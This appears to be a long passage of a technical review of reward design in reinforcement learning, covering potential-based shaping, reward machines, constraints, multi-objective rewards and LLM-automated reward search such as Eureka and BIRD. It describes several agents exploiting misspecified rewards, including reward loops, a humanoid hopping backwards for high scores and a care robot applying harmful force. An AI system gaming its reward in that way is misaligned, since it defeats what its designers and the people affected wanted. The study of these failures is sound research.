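The theorem also holds when the task reward is bad, so adding a potential-based term doesn't correct it. If the boat's designers had replaced the points for targets with a potential-based term and added nothing else, every policy would have had the same return. They would still have needed to write a reward for finishing first.

### How an episode ends

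The cancellation relies on $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappearing. In a task that ends after finitely many steps, this term remains, and an agent may be able to increase it by choosing which state to end in.

A bicycle agent starts where the potential is 0. It can stand still, for a true return of 0, or lunge towards the goal and fall over where the potential is 0.5, for a true return of −0.1. If the designer bases the potential only on distance to the goal, the agent also keeps 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the place where it fell. Its shaped return from lunging is then 0.35, so it learns to lunge and fall instead of standing still.

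The standard fix is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, whether the episode ended in success or failure. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ and notes that it was not part of the 1999 theorem. The leftover term only has to be independent of the agent's actions, but setting the potential to zero is the simplest way to ensure this. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule to episodes that training software cuts off after a fixed number of steps, a case that is easy to miss because nothing in the task marks the last state as an ending.

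### Where the domain knowledge goes

Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well from then on. The table starts with initial values, often zeros, and the algorithm updates it after each step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing those initial values.

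Imagine two learners that go through the same experience. One starts with zeros and receives the guidance term. The other receives only the task reward, but its Q-values for each state start at that state's potential. After any step, the first learner corrects its estimate $Q(s,a)$ in proportion to the error

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second learner's table holds $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. Its error is

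$$r + \gamma\max_{a'} \big(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big)$$

These are the same expression with the terms in a different order, so both learners make the same correction and their tables continue to differ by $\Phi(s)$. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. An agent that picks that action, apart from occasional random choices, will therefore behave identically in both cases.

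The domain knowledge in a potential is a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then overwrites. A potential that wrongly favours one side of a map slows training, but an algorithm that eventually finds the optimal policy will still find it. By contrast, the weight on a collision in the task reward reflects how bad people think collisions are, and more driving won't correct it.

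Because of this equivalence, a designer could skip the shaping and set the starting values directly. This is easy with a table, but a neural network computes its Q-values from shared weights, so it is hard to set a particular starting value for every state. Changing the reward is more convenient in that case. However, Wiewiora proved the exact equivalence for tables, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it carries over to neural networks.

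### Why shaping may not speed up learning

The theorem compares optimal policies. It does not establish how quickly an agent finds one, or what the agent does if training stops first.

An ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state. In the two-state loop, that is 0.9 for A and 1 for B. With these potentials, both correct moves get a shaped reward of 0, while going back from B gets −0.19. Because this signal separates right moves from wrong ones at every step, an agent might be expected to learn from it almost immediately.

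Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent had to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right and earned a reward only on arrival. They used the ideal potential and varied only the starting Q-values. With starting values of 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. With zeros, it improved quickly but took much longer to become stable. A slightly pessimistic starting value, 0.01 away from zero, solved that problem.

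At 1, every untried action looks better than the ones the agent has tried, so it has to try them all, perhaps several times. At −1, an early wrong move can look better than the untried alternatives, so the agent repeats it. All these runs had the same task reward and potential, and therefore the same optimal policy, but the agents were still very different at 100,000 steps.

To correct this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This shifts every shaped reward before the end of the episode by the same amount, so the designer can match the rewards to the starting values without changing the network. They report benefits in grid worlds and in two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. In theory, the constant does not change which policy is best, so the benefit comes entirely from the learning process.

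The shift causes a problem at the end of the episode, where the potential has to stay at zero. Suppose each step earns −1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the Q-values start at zero. The recommended constant is then −100, which adds 100 to the reward for every transition into a terminal state. Early in training, the agent therefore gets a large reward for ending the episode, even in failure. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which ending the agent reaches.

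The size of the potential also affects learning. If B in the loop had a potential of 2, finishing would earn 1 − 2 = −1 on that step, so an agent that reached the goal by chance would at first learn a negative value for finishing. Müller and Kudenko show that potentials need to stay between 0 and 1 to avoid this when the task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and Q-values start at zero.

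Smoothly varying potentials can also penalize progress. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that moves from a potential of 50 to 50.4 has made progress, but its guidance term is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. The potential would have to rise by more than 0.5 in a single step for the term to be positive. This discount effect cancels out in the total return, but early in learning it can discourage the moves that the designer wanted to encourage.

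Shaping can still be useful, but a proof of invariance cannot replace a comparison with an unshaped agent. Bahrpeyma cites 2023 work by Gupta and colleagues that found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance.

### Potentials that change during training

So far the potential has been fixed before training begins. Designers often want to revise it as the agent learns, or to give strong guidance early on and fade it out later. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to such cases in 2012. If $\Phi_k$ is the potential in use at step $k$, the guidance term becomes

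$$F_k(s, s') = \gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The subscripts ensure that the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state as it gained on entering. The sum then telescopes to $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ as before, as long as the potentials stay within fixed bounds and terminal states are handled correctly.

This is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose the agent enters B when its potential is 0.8 and gains 0.72. While the agent is there, an update lowers the potential to 0.5. If the program uses the new value when the agent leaves, the agent loses 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.27. An agent that could cause such updates could again gain reward by going in a loop.

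Fading out a shaping term by shrinking its weight causes the same problem. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying the whole term by a weight $w_k$ does not preserve the guarantee. The weight has to go inside the potential:

$$\gamma w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$$

In the loop, with B's potential at 0.5, if the weight drops from 1 to 0.8 while the agent is in B, the agent is left with 0.09 under the naive version and nothing under the correct one. This excess is proportional to the drop in weight, so fading the weight over many thousands of steps would add very little at each step. None of the methods with a preset schedule in Bahrpeyma's review uses the correct form.

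#### Potentials that the agent learns

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to supply one. Bahrpeyma reports that the method sped up training across a suite of Atari games and that its convergence proofs cover learners that use tables.

There is a gap between those results because a potential that follows a preset schedule depends only on time, which can be added to the description of the state, while a potential taken from the agent's estimates depends on everything the agent has learned. With learned estimates, the same move earns a different shaped reward depending on the agent's training history, and Bahrpeyma argues that invariance in the original task does not follow. Bahrpeyma still places *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* in the review's strongest class of guarantee, but only because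 its guidance term has the right form. The Atari result is therefore better evidence than this classification for using the method with neural networks.

Replay buffers cause a further difficulty. Many algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly, and a stored reward goes out of date when the potential changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns a potential from a vision-language model's preferences, revises it throughout training, and claims that the 2012 result still guarantees invariance. Bahrpeyma could not confirm this, because the method recalculates stored rewards and the published description leaves open how:

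- If it updates only the potential of the state the agent entered, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails.
- If it updates both potentials, the rewards have the valid fixed form until the next revision, but the agent faces a series of slightly different learning problems.

The second possibility is much less worrying because each of those problems has the same optimal policy. The revisions may slow or destabilise learning, but they do not change its goal.

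An earlier claim of this kind turned out to be false. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice reward into a changing potential. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can alter the optimal policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts. According to Bahrpeyma, they also found that correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit in their tests, which suggests that some of the apparent gain came from changing the task. The alternative from Behboudian and colleagues lets the advice influence which actions the agent chooses and reduces that influence to zero by the end of training.

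*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* addresses bonuses that do not have the potential-based form, such as those for curiosity. It compares the agent's estimates of the task return with and without the bonus and adjusts the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look as good as the best one. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare, this kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier corrections did no better than exploring without one. The method also assumes that the learning algorithm settles on a stable policy, and the quality of the adjustment depends on the accuracy of the return estimates.

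#### Guarantees and measured results

Bahrpeyma counts 21 shaping methods whose guidance changes during training. Six are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy exactly, and all six derive their guidance from the agent's experience. None of the methods that adjust guidance according to measured task performance has that guarantee. Bahrpeyma chose the methods by following citations, so the counts don't describe the whole field. The theory also doesn't rule out a method that adjusts guidance according to task performance and still preserves the optimal policy.

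A potential-based term keeps bad advice from changing the optimal policy, but an agent can still waste time following it. Testing the guidance against the task reward can reveal that waste. In 2020, Hu and colleagues used the true reward to train a second set of parameters that control how much weight a designer's shaping term gets in each situation. Their agents learned to use helpful terms and ignore harmful ones, though the extra layer of training adds considerable computation.

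## Rewards that depend on history, phase and constraints

Most of the rewards described so far are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many tasks don't fit this form, because the same action can be useful at one point in the task and pointless at another. For example, a laboratory robot that reaches the analysis bench has finished its job only if it is carrying a sample. If the state records only the robot's position, a Markov reward has to be the same whether or not the robot has the sample.

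Sometimes the designer can fix this by adding a sensor reading to the state, such as whether the gripper is holding something. That doesn't help when the reward depends on what happened earlier, for example whether the robot disinfected its gripper before it picked up the sample.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that even when a designer knows exactly which policies are acceptable, sometimes no Markov reward makes those policies optimal and all others worse. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state.

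Imagine a robot that alternates between two rooms and can either sweep or water the plants in each. It should sweep one room and water the plants in the other, and it doesn't matter which. Let sweeping earn $s_1$ in the first room and $s_2$ in the second, and let watering earn $w_1$ and $w_2$.

| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Water | Yes | $s_1 + w_2$ |
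| Water | Sweep | Yes | $w_1 + s_2$ |
| Sweep | Sweep | No | $s_1 + s_2$ |
| Water | Water | No | $w_1 + w_2$ |

The two acceptable policies together earn $s_1 + s_2 + w_1 + w_2$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So at least one unacceptable policy earns at least as much as one of the acceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting doesn't help, since it only scales the rewards from the second room. But a reward that depends on one step of history can solve the problem by giving a point whenever the robot changes jobs.

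Abel and colleagues also say that no Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction the agent chooses. This is a weak example if the agent always starts from the same cell in the middle, because a Markov reward can then produce the intended behaviour by favouring moves further out along the starting row or column. The task counts as inexpressible because the policy must also be right in cells the agent never reaches, and those cells do not affect the return measured from the start.

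To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. But people don't choose tasks at random, so these proportions are weak evidence about practical work. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also points out that the restrictions apply to rewards defined on the environment's own fixed set of states. A designer who can add to the state can often avoid them.

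### Reward machines

A reward could in principle depend on everything that has happened in an episode, but there are too many possible histories to learn about each one. With four possible moves, there are already over a million sequences of ten. A reward machine keeps a short summary instead. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop an idea they first proposed in 2018. In its simple form, a reward machine consists of:

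- a finite set of phases, including a starting phase and usually some that end the episode
- a set of events that a detector can recognise
- a rule that gives the next phase for each phase and event
- a rule that gives the reward for each of these moves.

Here is a machine for the task "collect the sample, then deliver it to the bench, and never enter the closed room":

| Phase | Event | Next phase | Reward |
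|---|---|---|---|
| Searching (start) | Picks up the sample | Carrying | 0 |
| Searching | Enters the closed room | Failed (end) | 0 |
| Searching | Anything else | Searching | 0 |
| Carrying | Reaches the bench | Delivered (end) | 1 |
| Carrying | Enters the closed room | Failed (end) | 0 |
| Carrying | Anything else | Carrying | 0 |

If the robot passes the bench, fetches the sample and returns to the bench, it earns 0, 0 and 1. It earns different rewards for the two visits because it is in a different phase each time.

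A reward machine has a finite set of phases, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. It can require three deliveries by having a phase for each, but it cannot require the robot to return as many samples as it took if there is no limit on how many it could take.

### Learning with the phase in the state

The reward depends on the past only through the phase, so it becomes Markov again once the state includes the phase. The robot can then use any standard learning algorithm to learn a value $Q(s, u, a)$ for each combination of position $s$, phase $u$ and action $a$. Including the phase makes the table larger. A grid with 108 cells and two phases in which the robot acts has 216 combinations of cell and phase.

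The agent can also learn about every phase from a single step. Suppose the robot reaches the bench while still searching. It earns nothing, but under the machine's rules the same step would have earned 1 if the robot had been carrying the sample. Toro Icarte and colleagues add this imagined experience to the training data, along with one for every other phase, so the robot learns the way to the bench before it first finds the sample. This works because the phase affects only the reward. If a heavy sample slows the robot, the state has to include the load, and what the robot learns about moving without the sample will be less useful.

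In the main grid world, an agent had to fetch coffee and mail or patrol four locations without breaking any decorations. Across 60 runs, agents with the imagined experiences quickly learned optimal behaviour and did far better than agents that only had the phase added to the state. A third method trained a separate policy for each move between phases. It learned faster at first but settled on worse behaviour, because it went to the nearest coffee machine even when another was on a better route to the office.

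The results were more mixed for a simulated running robot with six joints. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that when the robot had to run back and forth between two points, it completed about nine laps per episode with imagined experiences and six with separate policies. An agent with only the phase added was no better than random after 30 million steps. When the robot had to run to one distant point, imagined experiences helped only a little, because imagining the robot in another phase rarely produced a reward. Separate policies worked best on that task because the robot could learn from reaching each intermediate marker.

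### Machines from formulas and text

A designer can also write the task as a formula in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and have a program build the machine. The sample task might be:

$$\neg\text{closed} \;\,\mathsf{U}\;\, \big(\text{sample} \wedge (\neg\text{closed} \;\,\mathsf{U}\;\, \text{bench})\big)$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The robot must stay out of the closed room until it has the sample, and then stay out until it reaches the bench. One way to translate the formula into a machine is to work out what remains of it after each event. Once the robot has the sample, only "stay out until the bench" remains. Reaching the bench then makes the formula true, and entering the closed room before that makes it false. The original formula, the remaining part, true and false are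 the four phases of the machine above. The formula defines only what counts as success, so the designer still has to choose the rewards.

Language models can now write such machines from descriptions in ordinary language. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the phases and rewards, the code that detects events and a short description of each phase. A second model criticised the drafts, and a person could correct them. On three hard puzzles with keys and locked doors, agents trained with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while none of the comparison agents made progress. The machines also helped an agent mine a diamond in a game similar to Minecraft. The plain agents received a reward only at the end, so much of this gain may come simply from having intermediate rewards, which a person could also have written.

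*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) compared reward machines generated by a language model with versions written by experts. The two were equivalent in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six generated machines were malformed, which is easier to catch than a machine that runs properly but describes the wrong task. When given the experts' list of events, the model got all 120 right. But the researchers trained their agents with the expert-written machines, so they tested generation and learning separately.

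A vision-language model detected the events from images. Agents with a reward machine succeeded every time on a task that required visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in order. Agents succeeded 31% of the time when the same model judged progress on the whole task, and 14% of the time when it judged success. Recognising a green triangle in one picture is easier than working out from many pictures whether the agent visited the red one first.

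### When the event detector is wrong

A reward machine is only as reliable as its event detector. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The detector correctly detects a coffee machine 99% of the time in cells that have one, and correctly reports none 99% of the time in cells that don't. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, a coffee signal is right only about 65% of the time. In 108 visits, one to each cell, the detector would give about two correct signals and one false alarm. The grid has only one office, so with the same error rates, an office signal would be wrong more often than right.

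These errors also persist, because a single false alarm moves the reward machine to the phase for having coffee, and it later rewards the agent for arriving at the office without coffee. If false alarms are independent, an agent that spends 50 steps away from the coffee machines has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Tracking the probability of each phase can help, but not if the method treats repeated errors as independent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It assigns a 60% chance of gold to a cell that contains only pyrite. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its estimated probability of having found gold rises to 94% after three digs, although it has learned nothing new. Li and colleagues propose predicting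 the phase directly from the whole history, which avoids this mistake in principle. They assume that the true rewards are available during training, so a faulty detector misleads the agent about its phase but doesn't corrupt the reward.

In *RM-VLM*, the detector also determines the reward. The researchers tracked probabilities over phases and used facts about the environment, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. These are the success rates on simulated robot tasks:

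| Task | Every detection accepted | Probabilities tracked | True events supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Close the drawer and window, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Only the last task required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window, which it did least reliably. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also needed some correctly labelled runs to estimate how often the detector was wrong, so the method still needs some trustworthy measurements.

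### Penalties and constraints

The sample machine ends the episode when the robot enters the closed room, so the robot gains nothing by entering on purpose, but it may still risk entering by accident. Suppose a short route delivers the sample on the tenth step, but with a 10% chance that the robot slips into the closed room first, while a safe route delivers it on the twentieth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return is about 0.35 for the short route and 0.14 for the safe one, so the robot learns to take the short route.

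Ending the episode may also be impractical if the robot works all day. A designer might instead subtract a penalty each time the robot enters the room. Suppose each delivery earns 1 and takes 20 minutes through the closed room or 40 minutes around it. In an eight-hour shift, the robot can make 24 deliveries through the room or 12 around it. With a penalty of 0.4 per entry, going through the room earns 24 × 0.6 = 14.4, which is more than the 12 earned by going around. The robot therefore breaks the rule 24 times per shift despite the penalty.

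A penalty above 0.5 would stop this, but only while the alternatives stay the same. If building work lengthens the detour to an hour, the robot can make only 8 deliveries that way, and a penalty of 0.6 is no longer enough. A huge penalty can stop the robot from making deliveries at all. If every trip around the room has a 1% chance of an accidental entry, any penalty above 100 makes it better for the robot to stay where it is.

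A constraint lets the designer set a limit instead of a price. The agent maximises its expected return $J_R$ while keeping the expected number of violations $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

One way to train such an agent is to use a penalty $\lambda$, the multiplier, and adjust it as training proceeds:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

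The multiplier rises while there are too many violations and falls, but never below zero, when there are fewer than the limit allows. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast it changes. With $d = 0$, $\eta = 0.01$ and the original 40-minute detour, training might go like this if the robot finds the best route in each round:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Return through the room | Return around it | Entries per shift |
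|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 18.24 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 12.48 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 6.72 | 12 | 0 |

The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, and if the detour becomes longer, further training can raise the penalty. But the robot breaks the rule throughout the first three rounds, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a hospital. A limit on the average also permits a shift with many entries if enough other shifts have none. If no entry is acceptable, it is safer to block the actions that lead into the room, provided the designer knows which actions those are.

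Constraints can also produce behaviour that no fixed penalty would make the only best choice. If the designer allows six entries per shift, the best plan is six trips through the room and nine around it, for 15 deliveries. The robot makes every trip through the room if the penalty is just below 0.5, and none if it is just above. At exactly 0.5, all mixtures of the two routes are equally good. During training the multiplier therefore hovers around 0.5, and the robot may alternate between always and never using the room unless the training method averages its policies.

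### Whether one number can represent several goals

In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could give rise to intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They preferred a general method to special methods for several goals, because solving the general problem would also solve the special cases.

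Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also argued that a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy always has a weighted sum of 4, while the better of the two extreme policies has at least 5.

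How much this matters depends on whether the compromise must hold in every run. Someone who cares only about averages could toss a coin between the extreme policies and average 5 on each goal, which beats the balanced policy. But if each run concerns a different patient, a perfect result for one doesn't make up for a terrible result for the next. A single-number reward can still favour the balanced policy if it is given at the end of each run and equals the lower of the two scores. The agent then needs to track both scores during the run, so the reward depends on history again. The objection therefore applies to fixed weighted sums, but not to every single-number reward.

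Vamplew and colleagues also point to goals with strict priority, where any improvement in the first goal outweighs every improvement in the second. A weighted sum can approximate this. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training agents that search for information before they answer questions. The reward is the answer score plus 0.25 times the score for search progress, with both scores between 0 and 1. A perfect answer therefore always earns more than a worthless one. But an answer that scores 0.4 with full search progress earns 0.65, more than an answer that scores 0.6 with none. With a smaller weight, such reversals occur only between answers with closer scores, but they remain possible if answer scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

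Separate rewards can also express tasks that a single Markov reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (policies that don't choose actions at random), some list of Markov rewards characterises that set. For the robot in two rooms, it is enough to count sweeping and watering separately and require both totals to be above zero. This gives the same result as the earlier solution, without having to remember the last job.

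Vamplew and colleagues' most practical argument for learning about each goal separately is that preferences change. An agent that learns this way can adapt quickly when the trade-off changes, while one that has only received the total reward has no basis for doing so. But the first agent still has to choose one action at a time, so somebody has to supply a rule for weighing the goals against each other, and that rule can be wrong in the same ways as a weight.

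## Revising rewards by trial and error, by hand and with language models

Designers usually discover that a weight or a rule is wrong by training an agent and watching what it does. They then change the reward function and train again. Knox and colleagues asked researchers in autonomous driving how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted weights or terms in this way until the policy satisfied them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

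In each round of this loop, the designer learns how one policy behaves after one algorithm has trained it in the environments the designer happened to use. A mistake in the reward that has no effect under those conditions will remain after any number of revisions.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour each to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The task was a 200-step version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry-thirsty grid world, where the agent must drink before it can eat. As before, the score was the number of steps without hunger, and the reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants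 added something to it.

To check the submissions, the researchers calculated the best policy for each reward without using the participant's learning algorithm, and compared that policy's score with the best achievable score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written rewards that failed to encode the task.

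One of them assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. This ranks the four situations sensibly, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps from the water. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, so the agent reaches the food before it is thirsty again only about 39% of the time. When it doesn't, it loses a point on nearly every step of the walk back. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps.

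Most participants (83%) rated the situations one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for that situation. Comparing whole runs would make such mistakes easier to notice. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study on the same task in which a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs was available. Some practitioners also saw how well each candidate reward agreed with that ranking.

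Participants using trial and error often missed the problem because the food and water moved to new random corners each time they trained an agent. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by proposing environments in which the current reward may produce bad behaviour. In its user study, 14 robotics experts revised driving rewards over four rounds. The researchers then counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the track, that they had deliberately left out of the rewards.

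### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

A reward can also encode the task correctly but work well only with the algorithm the designer used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the hungry-thirsty task and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores during training. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each step of experience moves the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants. The highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25.

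With the same reward function, one algorithm earned a total score of 232,055 over 5,000 training episodes and another earned 107, out of a possible million. The researchers had picked this case because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the original gap was partly luck, but a big difference remained.

The correlations probably overstate the problem. Changing the discount factor changes the task as well as the learning, and rewards that work about equally well can swap ranks by chance. The finding that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards has a similar weakness. It covers only the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. The researchers counted 15 of them as overfitting because an earlier reward had beaten the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with at least one of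 three standard algorithms. That margin equals only four steps per 200-step episode, and people who tried more rewards had more chances to cross it.

Some losses were far larger than the threshold, though. One participant tried a reward with values between −0.1 and 1 that scored 138,092 with one of the standard algorithms, then submitted another with values up to 100 that scored 1,031. When two algorithms are compared on a reward tuned for one of them, the result may reflect the tuning rather than the algorithms.

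### Eureka and the automated loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the loop to GPT-4. The language model received a description of the task and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. The system trains a policy on each function that runs.
3. A fitness function, the $F$ of the reward design problem, scores each policy, for example by its success rate.
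4. The model receives the best reward, its score and a record of how the value of each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The record of the terms matters because a low score doesn't show which part of the reward is at fault. If one term hardly changes during training, the model can rescale or replace it. The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so they could train up to 400 policies before settling on a reward.

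On 9 tasks from one set of simulated robot environments and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another, the resulting rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The paper's claim to outperform human experts on 83% of tasks comes from these results, so that figure appears to include ties. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

Ma and colleagues kept training settings that other researchers had tuned to suit the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could query $F$ after every training run, and the final comparison also used $F$. The researchers retrained policies on the final rewards, which removes much of the luck in selecting a winner but doesn't correct any flaw in $F$.

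### Six methods and thirty design choices

Many variants of Eureka followed, usually with different models, simulators and amounts of training. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presented BIRD, a common framework that can run 14 published methods. The paper compared six of them on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight.

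REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks. It keeps several groups of rewards and combines them instead of revising only the best reward. RDA, which gets its feedback from a vision-language model watching the policies, did best on the fourth set. No other method consistently beat the rest. The sixth method, CARD, trained only about a tenth as much, and its scores fell less than the researchers expected.

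The study also tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- testing the saved version of a policy that earned the highest return under its own reward, instead of the version at the end of training
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- letting the model refer to the last four turns of its conversation.

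Showing the model the environment's source code, giving it tips on reward design and keeping a population of 16 rewards had no clear benefit. With 30 comparisons, one of the four successes could easily be due to chance. The researchers also combined simple choices by trial and error, starting from RDA and testing 24 configurations on four tasks. The resulting method and a version that used benchmark scores to select rewards took the top two places overall, even with the development tasks excluded.

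In a separate test, the researchers compared revising rewards with writing more of them at the start. They had Eureka write 16 candidate rewards and varied how it divided them into rounds. On seven of ten tasks, the division made little difference. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst. Feedback therefore seems to help mainly when the first attempts haven't already solved the task.

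### High scores for strange behaviour

The rankings in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* depend on the benchmarks' own measures of success. To check those measures, two raters, both authors of the paper, watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. Here are the completion ratings and benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

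| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top manipulation (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies (Gym MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Care of a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On the care tasks, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did, often because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. On the humanoid tasks, they gave much lower scores. The benchmark rewards an upright or crawling posture, forward speed and low effort, and the policies earned some of that reward without doing anything the raters would call walking or crawling.

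Of the 67 humanoid policies from the search, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward (the one that comes with the benchmark), and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. This doesn't show that a high reward makes behaviour stranger, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were the lowest possible.

Training algorithms often find odd solutions, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring trained policies. This shows that the reference reward is at fault, not just the training. Hopping backwards may be acceptable if a designer only wants the humanoid to cover ground, but the task description asked for walking or crawling.

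The scratching robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons is a clearer failure, because nobody would accept it as an alternative style. It scored well even though the care benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force. This may be because a short peak in force affects only a few of the 1,000 steps in an episode, so it lowers the total reward only slightly. A limit on the highest force would apply however short the peak was.

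### Diagnosing faults in model-written rewards

The methods in BIRD mostly search for a reward that scores well. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues instead tried to identify what was wrong with a reward and report it to the language model. Their main tests used small grid worlds with sparse rewards. In one of these, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

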